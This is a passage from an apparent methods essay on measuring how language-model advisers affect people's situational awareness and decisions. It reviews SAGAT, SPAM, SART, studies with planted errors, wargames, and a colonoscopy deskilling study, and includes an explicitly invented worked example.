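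A correct response also does not prove that the pilots understood the fault. Nine of the ten followed the assistant's recommendation in both scenarios, and the software had already selected the recommended action for them. Some may have worked out that one battery was failing and what that meant for the mission, while others may have just accepted the suggestion. The tenth pilot acted before any recommendation arrived, which is better evidence of awareness than the other nine pilots' responses.

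### A trial with a language-model planning assistant

The trial by Price and colleagues used language models, but it did not test participants' situational awareness or ask them to rate it. The trial came from CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Ten CAE employees with no military experience guarded the simulated site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They had to send a unit close to each threat to identify it, then send the right units to deal with it.

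One of the assistant's models wrote an overall plan at the start, a second suggested the next step whenever the event log changed, and a third answered questions. Each participant worked with and without the assistant, in quiet runs with five threats and busy runs with 14 threats that could overlap.

Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, and they would otherwise have spent most of that time looking at the simulation and the messages describing the threats. With the assistant, average time spent looking at the simulation fell by 26 per cent in quiet runs and 19 per cent in busy ones. Time spent on the threat messages fell by about a third.

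In busy runs, participants investigated 83.6 per cent of threats without the assistant and 67.1 per cent with it, so the number they never investigated doubled from about 2.3 to 4.6 out of 14. This is the trial's closest result to a measure of awareness, because participants normally learned what a threat was by investigating it. The drop was statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that task performance was comparable across conditions.

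Other explanations are possible. Participants resolved about six of the 14 threats with or without the assistant, so those who had it may have sensibly concentrated on fewer threats. The planning model had also read the scenario files, so the assistant could reveal what a threat was before anyone investigated it. Some participants may therefore have known about threats that they never sent a unit to see.

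The assistant may also have been unusually distracting. Its output was dense text in a separate window, and it had no information about where the units were. Participants were new to both the task and the software. A better interface might have taken less attention, and experienced officers might have known when to ignore the assistant. Price and colleagues say that a closer analysis of where people looked could show whether such an assistant harms situational awareness, but a person can look at a symbol without understanding it.

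The NASA assistant helped pilots notice a fault, while the CAE assistant seems to have made people notice less. A plausible reason is that the CAE assistant gave people more to read. It produced new text whenever the event log changed, which happened most when participants were busiest. NASA's assistant sent a few short messages, each about a specific change in the drones or the weather. However, each trial had only ten people, and the tasks were very different. A direct test would be to give the same people the same advice in both forms and then check which threats they knew about.

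## Measuring situational awareness

In the NASA trial, researchers asked drone pilots how aware they felt, and in the CAE trial they recorded where people looked. Neither method shows whether a person knew what was going on. Human factors researchers have tested this more directly since the 1980s, mostly in simulators, by asking people what is happening and comparing their answers with what was actually happening. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) drew on 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies and identified 38 tools for measuring situational awareness, most of which had little evidence behind them.

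### Freezing the exercise

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, in 1988. Researchers first interview experts about a job. They list its goals, the decisions each goal requires and the facts each decision depends on, then turn those facts into questions about perception, comprehension and projection. Each question should be relevant, clear and easy to mark right or wrong, according to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*.

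Researchers stop a simulation at a random moment and blank every display. The participant answers questions about the situation from memory, and the simulation resumes. An air traffic controller, for example, might have to say where each aircraft was, which pairs were too close together and which would be too close in five minutes. The researchers score the answers against what was true when the simulation stopped.

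Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes per scenario, each with 10 to 15 questions and lasting no more than two minutes. Freezes should be three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes. They also recommend giving participants three to five practice runs, and advise against adding up scores across the three levels, since a total can hide a gain at one level and a loss at another.

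In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley counted how often SAGAT detected a difference between conditions that should differ in theory, such as two levels of automation. It did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly and had enough participants.

These figures are hit rates, which mean little without false-alarm rates. A measure that showed a difference in every study, real or not, would score 100 per cent. Researchers who test twelve independent questions separately, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, have a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one difference where none exists. Studies in which SAGAT showed no difference may also be less likely to be published.

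Endsley has a stake in the technique, and Moens and colleagues note that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from her reviews, though these cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. Bakdash and colleagues said in 2020 that she had selected results by statistical significance, and argued that this can make a measure seem to predict performance better than it does.

Critics of the freeze worry that the questions change what people know. A coordinator who is asked about the hill road learns that it matters, and she may watch it once the exercise resumes. If she has a chatbot, she can ask it about the road immediately, so the questions could help people with a chatbot more than people without one. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, even propose using such questions to keep air traffic controllers engaged while they supervise automation.

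Endsley's comparison includes 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT worsens performance or increases workload, and none found that it did. But SAGAT's questions could make people more aware without making them perform worse, so these findings don't resolve the critics' objection.

Because SAGAT blanks the display, it is also partly a test of memory. *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams* (Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues) describes an experiment in which people with better working memory scored higher when the display was covered, but not when it was visible. This link weakened with practice. Endsley's meta-analysis found no support for a link between working memory and SAGAT scores, so memory may matter mainly for beginners.

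### Asking while the displays stay live

Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which questions participants while the displays stay on and the task continues. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, often by telephone, and asks it when the participant accepts. The delay before accepting measures workload, and the time taken to answer correctly measures awareness. An operator who knows where to find a fact should answer faster than one who has to search for it.

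Unlike SAGAT, SPAM therefore gives people credit for knowing where to look. A separate paper by Strybel cites evidence that SPAM response times predicted how well novice controllers performed, even after researchers allowed for differences in cognitive skill. But SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64 per cent of studies. Participants can put off a question until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when they are least aware.

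The questions can also interfere with the task. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload. *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques in a Low Fidelity Air Traffic Control* (Pierce, Strybel and Vu, 2008) found that response times predicted performance better than the accuracy of the answers did, but that performance declined when participants answered questions during the task. In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, Zhang (2016) found that air traffic control students did worse just after a question than just before it, despite a "Ready" signal.

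*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) tested which questions interfere most. Fifty psychology students with no experience of air traffic control directed simulated aircraft for 16 minutes. Every two minutes, the researcher phoned with three yes-or-no questions. Some students got only perception questions, some only comprehension questions, some only projection questions, and some a mixture. A control group got no calls.

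Students in the control group let the fewest pairs of aircraft come too close together, and those who answered projection questions let the most. All the students then worked through a rotated version of the same scenario with mixed questions, and the groups no longer differed significantly in how often aircraft came too close. The paper concludes that the interference is small and short-lived enough for SPAM to remain useful.

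That conclusion is reasonable, although groups of about ten beginners give only rough estimates. The larger problem for studies of advisers is that projection questions, which are needed to show whether people know where a situation is heading, seem to interfere most. An adviser that takes over part of the task would also leave people more attention for the telephone, so they might answer faster without knowing any more.

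### Ratings, planted events and eye movements

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, is a questionnaire that participants complete after the task. In the ten-item version, they give ratings from 1 to 7 for how much the situation demanded of their attention (three items), how much attention they could supply (four items) and how well they understood it (three items). The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

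SART scores range from −14 to 46. The questionnaire is inexpensive and doesn't interrupt anyone but, like the NASA pilots' ratings, it can't detect what people failed to notice. A good outcome can also lead people to rate their awareness more highly. Most studies have found no significant correlation between SART and tests such as SAGAT. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers to factual questions but less accurate.

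A tidy summary from a language model makes a situation seem less demanding, which raises the score under SART's formula even if the reader understands no more than before. SART is better treated as a measure of confidence and compared with a test of what people know.

A trained observer can also rate how people behave. One such scale, SABARS, was designed for infantry platoon leaders. In a study of 14 infantry participants, SABARS ratings correlated positively with SAGAT scores. However, observer ratings tend to be less reliable for awareness than for other skills such as communication. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a review of 15 instruments, found too little good evidence to recommend any of them as the most suitable. Awareness is harder to rate when people have an adviser, because an officer can sound well informed just by reading a summary aloud, and one who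 studies the file silently gives the observer nothing to rate.

Researchers can also plant an event, such as a failing battery, and record whether people respond and how quickly. This shows whether awareness made a practical difference, but a person may notice the event and decide not to act, or act without understanding it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. If people have an adviser, the planted event should be one the adviser fails to report, and the right response should differ from the adviser's current recommendation. Otherwise, as in the NASA trial, people could respond correctly just by following the advice.

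Eye tracking continuously records where people look, which is mainly evidence about perception. Ten studies compared it with SAGAT or a variant, and four found a significant correlation. Eye movements also change with workload. In a study of an adviser, eye tracking can show whether people looked at the original reports or only at the summary, but not what they learned from either.

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) proposes a less intrusive method for military exercises. Soldiers already report what they observe, so researchers could score those reports against ground truth for accuracy, completeness and timeliness. The paper stresses that nobody has validated this method yet. The method would also fail if a language model drafted the reports, because the score would then partly measure the model's contribution.

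### Whether the chat stays visible

Researchers testing a language-model adviser have to decide whether participants can use the chat while answering questions about the situation. If the chat stays open, participants can paste in each question, and their scores will mostly reflect the adviser's knowledge. Closing it makes the scores reflect what participants would know if they had to decide immediately, but may underrate people who can look things up quickly.

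The best solution is to test people with the chat closed and then with it open. At each freeze, the researcher closes the chat and all files and asks questions as in SAGAT. After the last freeze, the researcher reopens everything, asks new, equally difficult questions, and records how long each answer takes and where the participant finds it. The closed-chat questions have to come first because people who search for answers learn facts that they could then repeat from memory.

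The open questions measure what people can find out once somebody has told them what to ask. A commander would score high on these and low on the closed questions if she could ask her adviser anything but didn't know that the enemy had crossed the river. For a fair comparison, people without an adviser should also answer with their files closed and then open.

SAGAT is practical even with a large staff. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a training exercise in which a SAGAT questionnaire appeared on every staff member's screen at two set times each day. If the staff have a chatbot, random times would be safer, because people who expect questions at noon could ask it for a briefing just beforehand.

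### Questions about the adviser

Researchers should also test what people know about the adviser itself, with a few questions such as these:

- **Sources:** Which of these reports did the adviser use?
- **Omissions:** Which of these records could it not search?
- **Uncertainty:** Which of its claims rested on a single report?

These need a separate score. The omissions question covers which records the adviser can't access, because people can name a missing fact only if they have seen it elsewhere. But a coordinator who has never opened the telephone log can still know that the adviser has no access to it.

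People answering questions about the situation should have a "don't know" option and should rate their confidence in each answer. A coordinator who doesn't know whether a bridge is open will probably send somebody to look, but one who is wrongly 95 per cent sure that it is open may send the buses across. QUASA, an existing technique, combines true-or-false questions with confidence ratings, and it detected the expected difference in four of six studies.

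### Tracing an answer to the evidence or the summary

In a commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), Charles Billings objected that nobody can measure an abstraction such as situational awareness. But he accepted that researchers can measure what a person knows about the relevant parts of a situation. He also endorsed Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness (a perfect match with reality), attainable awareness (the most a perfect observer could know from the available information) and the awareness a person actually has.

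When an adviser summarises the evidence, people who read all of it can reach a different level of situational awareness from people who read only the summary. Researchers can find out which level a participant is closer to by controlling whether each fact appears in the evidence, the summary or both.

| Where the fact appears | What a right answer suggests | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
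| **Evidence and summary** | The person read at least one of them. | The person missed or forgot the fact. |
| **Evidence only** | The person read the evidence. | The person relied on the summary, or missed the fact in the evidence. |
| **Evidence, with an error in the summary** | The person checked the summary or reached the answer independently. | The person adopted the error, if the answer matches it. |
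| **Neither** | The person guessed or already knew. | The person had no way to know. |

Some right answers will be lucky guesses. If a question has four options and people who don't know the answer choose at random, the share who know it, p, satisfies:

share correct = p + 0.25 × (1 − p)

Suppose 40 per cent of participants correctly answer a four-option question whose answer appears only in the evidence. If participants who don't know the answer guess at random, only about one in five learned it from the evidence (p = 0.2).

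When a fact is in both the evidence and the summary, researchers can't tell from a right answer which one the person used. They can include the fact in the summary for a random half of participants and compare the two halves' answers. Asking people where they learned something is easier but less reliable, because they may not remember.

Researchers sometimes measure a team's shared awareness by how much its members' answers overlap. A team whose members had all read the same wrong summary would score very high, so researchers should count only agreement on correct answers.

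### Decisions in which nothing moves

An analyst with a folder of reports or a doctor with a written case has no simulation to freeze. SPAM also works poorly for these tasks because response time depends heavily on reading speed.

Researchers can still use the main idea of SAGAT. They first write down the truth about an invented case, then produce documents from it, including some that are incomplete or wrong. Participants read the documents and consult the adviser. Just before participants decide, the researchers close the file and the chat and ask questions about the case. Because the questions might change the decision, a random half of participants should answer them only after deciding.

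One round of questions is enough if the case never changes. To create a developing situation, researchers can release the documents in batches and ask a round of questions after each one. To test projection, they can ask what the next batch will contain. The right prediction should follow from the evidence already in the file, because otherwise a lucky guess would score better than sound reasoning.

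Real historical cases are riskier because a language model may have learned the outcome during training. A model asked about the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun could answer from its training data rather than from the articles given to the analyst.

### Twelve questions in a river town

Suppose 40 emergency coordinators take part in an exercise based on the river town. Twenty have only the incoming reports, and the other 20 also have a language-model adviser that summarises the reports. In this version, the adviser correctly reports that the river is falling, but it names a levee failure as the main danger and leaves out the calls about cracks in the ground. At 2:20 a.m., the researchers freeze the exercise, turn off every screen and ask the coordinators twelve questions. The results below are invented.

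| Question | Correct answer | Answer in the summary | Right without adviser (of 20) | Right with adviser (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | | | | |
| Is the river rising or falling? | Falling | Correct | 12 | 19 |
| How many buses are available? | Six | Correct | 9 | 18 |
| Which shelter is full? | The school | Correct | 8 | 18 |
| What have residents reported? | Cracks in the ground | Missing | 13 | 7 |
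| **Comprehension** | | | | |
| What is the main danger to the east bank? | A landslide | Wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Can the open shelters take everyone? | No | Correct | 9 | 16 |
| Can the hospital receive casualties? | Yes | Correct | 10 | 15 |
| What burst the water main? | Moving ground | Wrong | 11 | 6 |
| **Projection** | | | | |
| Will the river be higher or lower at dawn? | Lower | Correct | 12 | 13 |
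| Which road is likely to close first? | The hill road | Wrong | 13 | 4 |
| Which streets are likely to be hit first? | Those below the slope | Wrong | 12 | 4 |
| How many people will still be on the east bank at four o'clock? | About 300 | Missing | 11 | 8 |

Coordinators averaged 6.60 correct answers out of 12 without the adviser and 6.65 with it. Reporting only these totals would hide that the average perception score rose from 2.10 to 3.10 out of 4, while the average projection score fell from 2.40 to 1.45. Comprehension stayed at 2.10 because gains on the shelters and the hospital offset losses on the landslide and the water main.

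What the summary said about each question explains these results better than the question's level does. The share of right answers rose from 50 to 83 per cent where the summary contained the correct answer, but fell from 60 to 24 per cent where it was wrong and from 60 to 38 per cent where the answer was missing. The summary correctly answered three of the four perception questions but only one of the four projection questions. Researchers who hadn't checked this difference might have concluded that advisers are generally bad for projection. To test that claim, they would need summaries that were right equally often at each level.

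After the exercise, the coordinators fill in SART, with these average ratings:

| | Understanding | Demand | Supply | SART score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without adviser** | 12 | 16 | 20 | 12 − (16 − 20) = 16 |
| **With adviser** | 16 | 11 | 18 | 16 − (11 − 18) = 23 |

Judged by self-ratings alone, the adviser raised awareness by 7 points. Coordinators with the adviser felt they understood more, which added 4 points, and found the situation less demanding, which added 5, but they gave it less attention, which took away 2. Yet only 4 of these 20 coordinators knew that the hill road was likely to close first, compared with 13 of the 20 without the adviser.

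## Designing studies that can detect the effects

Researchers who freeze an exercise may find that coordinators with an adviser know less about a landslide than those without one. To conclude that the adviser caused the difference, they also have to control who gets the adviser and when its advice is wrong. There are several ways to do this, each suited to a different question.

| Design | What researchers can learn from it |
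|---|---|
| **Decide, receive advice, decide again** | How far advice moves people who already have an answer |
| **Random assignment to an adviser or none** | What access to the adviser changes |
| **Errors planted at random** | What wrong advice does on the same cases |
| **The same advice as prose, a label or raw evidence** | Whether the form of the advice matters |
| **Wargames with human teams** | How an adviser affects a staff as a situation develops |
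| **Field trials with logs** | What happens in ordinary work |
| **Withdrawal tests** | What people can still do without the adviser |

### Answering before and after the advice

When people answer, see advice and answer again, researchers can see which answers changed and calculate correction and retention rates. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. This separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the model's diagnosis, at least for people who have already seen the diagnosis.

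Answers can also improve on a second attempt without any advice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice in one day, the second time with a language model's help. They could not consult books or websites between the rounds, but they had already thought about every case once. A control group should therefore answer twice without advice. If the control group's accuracy rises from 60 to 64 per cent while the advised group's rises from 60 to 75, the advice accounts for 11 of the 15 points.

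Committing to a first answer may also make people defend it. Researchers can have a random half of the participants skip the first answer to see what happens when people ask a chatbot before forming a view.

### Working with or without an adviser

Randomly assigning the adviser should make the two groups otherwise similar, but researchers still have to choose what the control group may use. The trial by Goh and colleagues shows what GPT-4 adds to doctors' usual references, and the one by Cusacovich and colleagues what an assistant adds to a doctor with no outside help.

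Researchers should record time as well as accuracy, since an adviser that saves time may be worth having even if accuracy stays the same. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 in the trial by Goh and colleagues averaged 519 seconds per case, while those without it averaged 565. That difference could be due to chance. The doctors in Madrid took 10.7 per cent longer with their assistant.

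Researchers can randomise people or cases. Cusacovich and colleagues randomised cases, so every doctor worked both with and without the assistant, and differences in skill between doctors had less effect on the comparison. But they didn't give each doctor equal numbers of both, and one doctor had 15 consultations with the assistant and only five without. Giving every doctor ten of each, in random order, would have prevented this.

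When the same people work both with and without an assistant, habits from one condition can carry over to the other. A doctor who used an assistant in the morning may search less carefully without it in the afternoon, which would make the assistant look more useful than it is. Randomly assigning each person to only one condition avoids this problem but requires more participants.

### The same advice in different forms

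To find out whether prose persuades people more than a label, researchers should fix the verdict before writing the different versions. Spitzer and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4 separately for each format, so its accuracy differed between formats. The average length also differed, from 63 words for the bare diagnosis to 189 for the step-by-step reasoning and 209 for the list.

One more group should see only the raw evidence, and the other groups should have access to the same evidence. Otherwise, people who read the prose may do better just because it mentions facts that the others never saw.

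### Why researchers plant errors

An adviser's natural mistakes tend to fall on hard cases, which people often get wrong anyway. On the questions CORA got wrong, for example, the physicians who used it were less accurate even before they saw its advice. Seeded errors remove this difference in difficulty, because researchers can give some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same case.

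In the protocol for their first trial, Qazi and colleagues specified subtle, clinically significant errors that trained doctors should still be able to identify. That last condition is essential because people can't be expected to catch an error unless it conflicts with something they know or can look up. The researchers also randomised the case order so that physicians would not spot a pattern.

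Natural errors are also often too rare to study. Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in accuracy from 80 per cent without advice to 65 per cent with wrong advice. The number of independent decisions they need in each group, or arm, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real fall, at 80 per cent. With accuracies of 0.80 and 0.65, n is just over 135, so the researchers need about 136 decisions per arm.

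Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.2 and each person makes eight of these decisions, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4

The researchers then need about 326 decisions per arm, or 41 people making eight each.

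If the adviser is naturally wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a study needs 6,800 decisions per arm to include even 136 errors. One person would have to work through about 400 cases to encounter eight errors.

Cusacovich and colleagues dealt with this partly by choosing hard cases, on which their assistant was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations. Those 98 were still too few, with 47 in one condition and 51 in the other. To detect a difference as large as the one they estimated, 38.8 against 55.8 per cent, they would have needed about 130 consultations with wrong advice in each condition, before any allowance for repeated decisions by the same doctor.

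### A protocol in full

An experiment with emergency coordinators could use these numbers as follows.

1. **Recruit 90 coordinators and assign them at random.** Half get a language-model adviser and half do not. This leaves room for four people in each arm to drop out.
2. **Write 40 invented cases.** Each has a folder of documents and four options, such as evacuating now or waiting, of which one is correct. A pilot with other coordinators should confirm that people working alone get about 80 per cent right.
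3. **Prepare the advice.** The researchers run a fixed version of the model 50 times on each case and keep one right and one wrong recommendation. If the model never errs on a case, they instruct it to argue for a wrong option. Every wrong recommendation must contradict at least one document in the folder.
4. **Rotate the errors.** The researchers divide the cases into five sets of eight. Nine coordinators get wrong advice on the first set, nine on the second and so on, with right advice on the other 32 cases. Nine coordinators without an adviser are matched to each set for comparison.
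5. **Run the cases over two half-days.** At eight minutes each, 40 cases take just over five hours. Everyone has the folder, and those with the adviser know that it can be wrong but not how often.
6. **Test awareness and deliberation on a few cases.** After some decisions, the researchers close every file and ask about the situation. The software records which documents people opened throughout.
7. **Compare the groups as assigned.** The main result is accuracy on the eight cases in each coordinator's set, and the researchers register it in advance. They keep coordinators who ignored the adviser in its group, because removing them would undo the randomisation.

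Rotating the errors gives every case wrong advice for some coordinators and right advice for others. Without rotation, the study would have only eight faulty recommendations, and its results would mostly reflect how misleading those eight were.

Suppose coordinators with the adviser are right in 92 per cent of cases when its advice is right and 65 per cent when it is wrong. If the adviser errs in a fifth of the experiment's cases, their average is 86.6 per cent. With an adviser that errs in 2 per cent of cases, the same two rates give 0.98 × 92 + 0.02 × 65, or about 91.5 per cent. But when errors are that rare, coordinators' accuracy on wrong advice might be lower than 65 per cent, since people who seldom meet errors may stop looking for them.

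The researchers could add a third group that sees bare labels, but the difference between prose and labels is probably smaller. If labels reduced accuracy to 70 per cent and prose to 65, they would need more than 400 people in each of those groups to detect the difference. It would therefore make sense to compare prose and labels in a separate study, perhaps with less specialised participants.

### When participants suspect a trap

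A coordinator who catches one glaring error may conclude that the exercise is testing whether she catches errors. She will then reject more wrong advice than she would at work, and probably more right advice too. The study would therefore underestimate both the harm and the usefulness of the adviser.

A study that plants errors in the advice can include a comparison group that gets only correct advice. If participants who see the planted errors accept correct advice less often than this group does, the errors have changed their behaviour. That alone doesn't prove they suspected the errors were deliberate, since it is reasonable to trust an adviser less after seeing it fail.

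Researchers should ask all participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, and only then whether they believed errors had been planted. The group without planted errors provides a baseline. If 15 of 45 people given planted errors say yes, the errors seem to have made many people suspicious, but this is much less likely if 12 of 45 people given none also say yes.

Dropping suspicious participants from the analysis could leave a group that seems more gullible than the full sample, because the suspicious ones may be the most careful.

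The first planted error is the cleanest test because participants have not yet encountered one. Researchers with access to many people could plant just one error per person. They would need 136 people per arm instead of 41, but each person could see 49 correct recommendations and one wrong one, which matches an adviser that errs in 2 per cent of cases.

Building up trust first has the opposite risk. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with a run of correct suggestions, so the radiologists had just learned to trust the system and were probably easier to mislead than if the errors had been spread evenly from the start.

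### Keeping the adviser the same

A language-model adviser can change during a study if the company that supplies the model alters it. Cusacovich and colleagues used one version of their assistant throughout, without updates or bug fixes, but it ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so it could still have changed if OpenAI altered those models. Researchers should record the dated version of the model, its hidden instructions, its temperature and the documents it can search. If they run a model with published weights on their own computers, they can also keep a copy so that others can repeat the study after the commercial version is withdrawn.

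Even a frozen model can give different answers to the same question. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 got only three more of the 20 cases right with its best format than with its worst, so another run might have ranked the formats differently. Researchers can estimate the model's error rate on each case by running it many times, but even 50 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of almost 6 per cent.

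The cases used in a study may be in the model's training data. Spitzer and colleagues tested for this by asking GPT-4 to continue shortened versions of their case descriptions, which came from a medical journal's public quiz. Its continuations bore little resemblance to the originals, so it had probably not memorised the text. It could still have learned the answers from discussions of the same cases, which is why newly written cases are safer.

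Conversation adds another difficulty because people influence the advice they get. The assistant in Madrid received only what the doctor and the simulated patient said, so a doctor who forgot to ask about travel might never see malaria suggested. Such a doctor is more likely to get wrong advice, but also more likely to make the wrong diagnosis even without advice. If researchers only compare doctors who got right advice with those who got wrong advice, they may blame the advice for errors caused by the doctors' poor questioning.

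Cusacovich and colleagues reduced this problem by generating hidden suggestions for the unassisted consultations. Some of it remains because the visible assistant also suggested questions to ask, and those questions could have changed which consultations ended in wrong advice.

A researcher can avoid this by randomly assigning whether the adviser's first recommendation is right or wrong, and instructing the model to defend it in later answers. Some participants will still get the model to correct its error, but they belong in the group assigned wrong advice, because asking good questions is one way people protect themselves. Fixed text would give everyone identical advice, but the experiment would no longer test an adviser that answers questions.

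Full dialogue logs let researchers check what each person was told. Cusacovich and colleagues reviewed their transcripts and found 16 of 260 consultations in which the simulated patient departed from its role. Excluding those consultations raised the estimated benefit of the assistant slightly, from 12.3 to 13.2 percentage points, so the departures don't explain the result.

### Wargames with human teams

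In a wargame, people play commanders or officials, and their decisions change what happens next. Researchers can use wargames to study decisions that are too rare or dangerous to study otherwise. In 1983, as Keating recounts, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to alert his superiors when a computerised system reported an American missile launch, and he was right that the report was false. In a game, researchers could give the same false warning to a hundred teams and record what each one decides.

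Unlike a medical trial, a wargame can also include an opposing team that plants reports for the adviser to find. Researchers can then follow a false claim from the chat to the intelligence officer's briefing and the commander's order, and see where somebody might have stopped it. Reporters could reconstruct only part of that path for the claim about the Chinese ship.

The number of teams is the main limit on what a study can detect. Five officers who jointly decide on one order count as one observation, so detecting a fall from 80 to 65 per cent in correct decisions takes 136 teams per arm, or 1,360 people across two arms. A wargame with 20 teams per arm would be large by most standards, but it could reliably detect only a fall as large as from about 80 to 40 per cent.

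A wargame team that loses a bridge in the first hour faces a different problem in the second hour from a team that held it. Their later decisions aren't comparable, so researchers can't simply count every order as another comparable observation. They can return all the teams to the same situation at the start of each stage, though this makes the wargame less realistic.

Players also know that nobody will die, so they may take more risks than they would in war, or they may take fewer because senior officers are watching. Umpires who know which teams have the adviser may judge those teams' plans differently, so someone who doesn't know should score the written orders. The result also depends on the scenario, since a staff with an adviser may do badly in one river crossing because of something specific to that crossing.

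Wargames are therefore better for discovering how an adviser can mislead a staff than for estimating how often it will. If a staff stops discussing alternatives after reading the adviser's summary, a researcher can turn that moment into a short case and give it to several hundred officers individually.

### Trials in ordinary work

People at work have to answer for their decisions in a way that players and experimental participants do not. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University of London, suggests that experts might agree with an AI system because, if they overruled it and turned out to be wrong, they would have to defend that decision. A simulation with no consequences would not reproduce this pressure.

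ACCEPT, a trial of AI in bowel cancer screening, shows how to randomise during ordinary work. At the Polish centres described in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. A military headquarters could switch a language-model adviser on and off in the same way for routine planning.

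Logs of voluntary use are much easier to get but can be very misleading. Suppose easy and hard cases are equally common, and doctors are right on 90 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones, whether or not they consult an adviser. If they consult it on 20 per cent of the easy cases and 80 per cent of the hard ones, they will be right in 66 per cent of the cases where they consulted it and 84 per cent of the others. The adviser will seem to lower accuracy by 18 percentage points, although it has no effect.

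Randomising access can be ethical when people already do the work both with and without the tool, which was one reason the ACCEPT trial could treat patients either way. Deliberately wrong advice is harder to justify because it can cause errors. The protocol above needs 41 people to decide eight cases each with wrong advice, or 328 decisions in total. If accuracy falls by the 15 points the study is looking for, about 49 of those decisions will be wrong because of the experiment. These errors harm nobody in a simulation, but in a hospital the patients would bear the harm, even though it is the doctors who might agree to take part.

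A planted error in a military system could also spread beyond the participants, as the claim about the ship's cargo apparently did. Researchers should therefore keep planted reports on a closed network and tell participants afterwards which statements were false.

Safer methods can provide part of the information that researchers would get from seeding wrong advice into live work. Researchers can run an adviser in the background during live work, without showing anyone its advice, to measure how often it errs and how often people make the same mistake unaided. Hospitals can also plant errors in reviews of old, closed cases. Airport security already tests screeners on the job, using software that inserts images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards. An imaginary weapon causes a minute's delay, but a test using wrong advice about a drug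 dose would need somebody standing by to stop the injection, and that safeguard can fail.

### Taking the adviser away

None of these comparisons shows whether people lose skill from working with an adviser. To find out, researchers have to test people without the adviser after they have worked with it. The best-known study of this concerns an AI system that marks suspected growths on screen during a colonoscopy, not a language model.

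Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres. The procedures took place in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

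After AI was introduced, this rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that the extra workload might have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, since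 the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of them.

The colonoscopies done with AI strengthen this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, below the 28.4 per cent found before AI was introduced, even though AI had raised the rate by about 8 points on average in earlier randomised trials. The data fit a change in patients or workload, which would lower the rate both with and without AI. They also fit Budzyń and colleagues' interpretation that working with AI had made doctors worse without it, in which case trials that compare the two may exaggerate the benefit of AI.

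The fall was also uneven. It was about 12 and 8 points at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and about 1 and 4 points at the others. Unusually high rates tend to drop back on their own, as the researchers acknowledge. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists and by 2.9 among the 14 men, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the result depends so much on a few people, it might not recur with a different 19 endoscopists. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

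Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. In a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the task when a tool reliably handles one. Budzyń and colleagues answered that they meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

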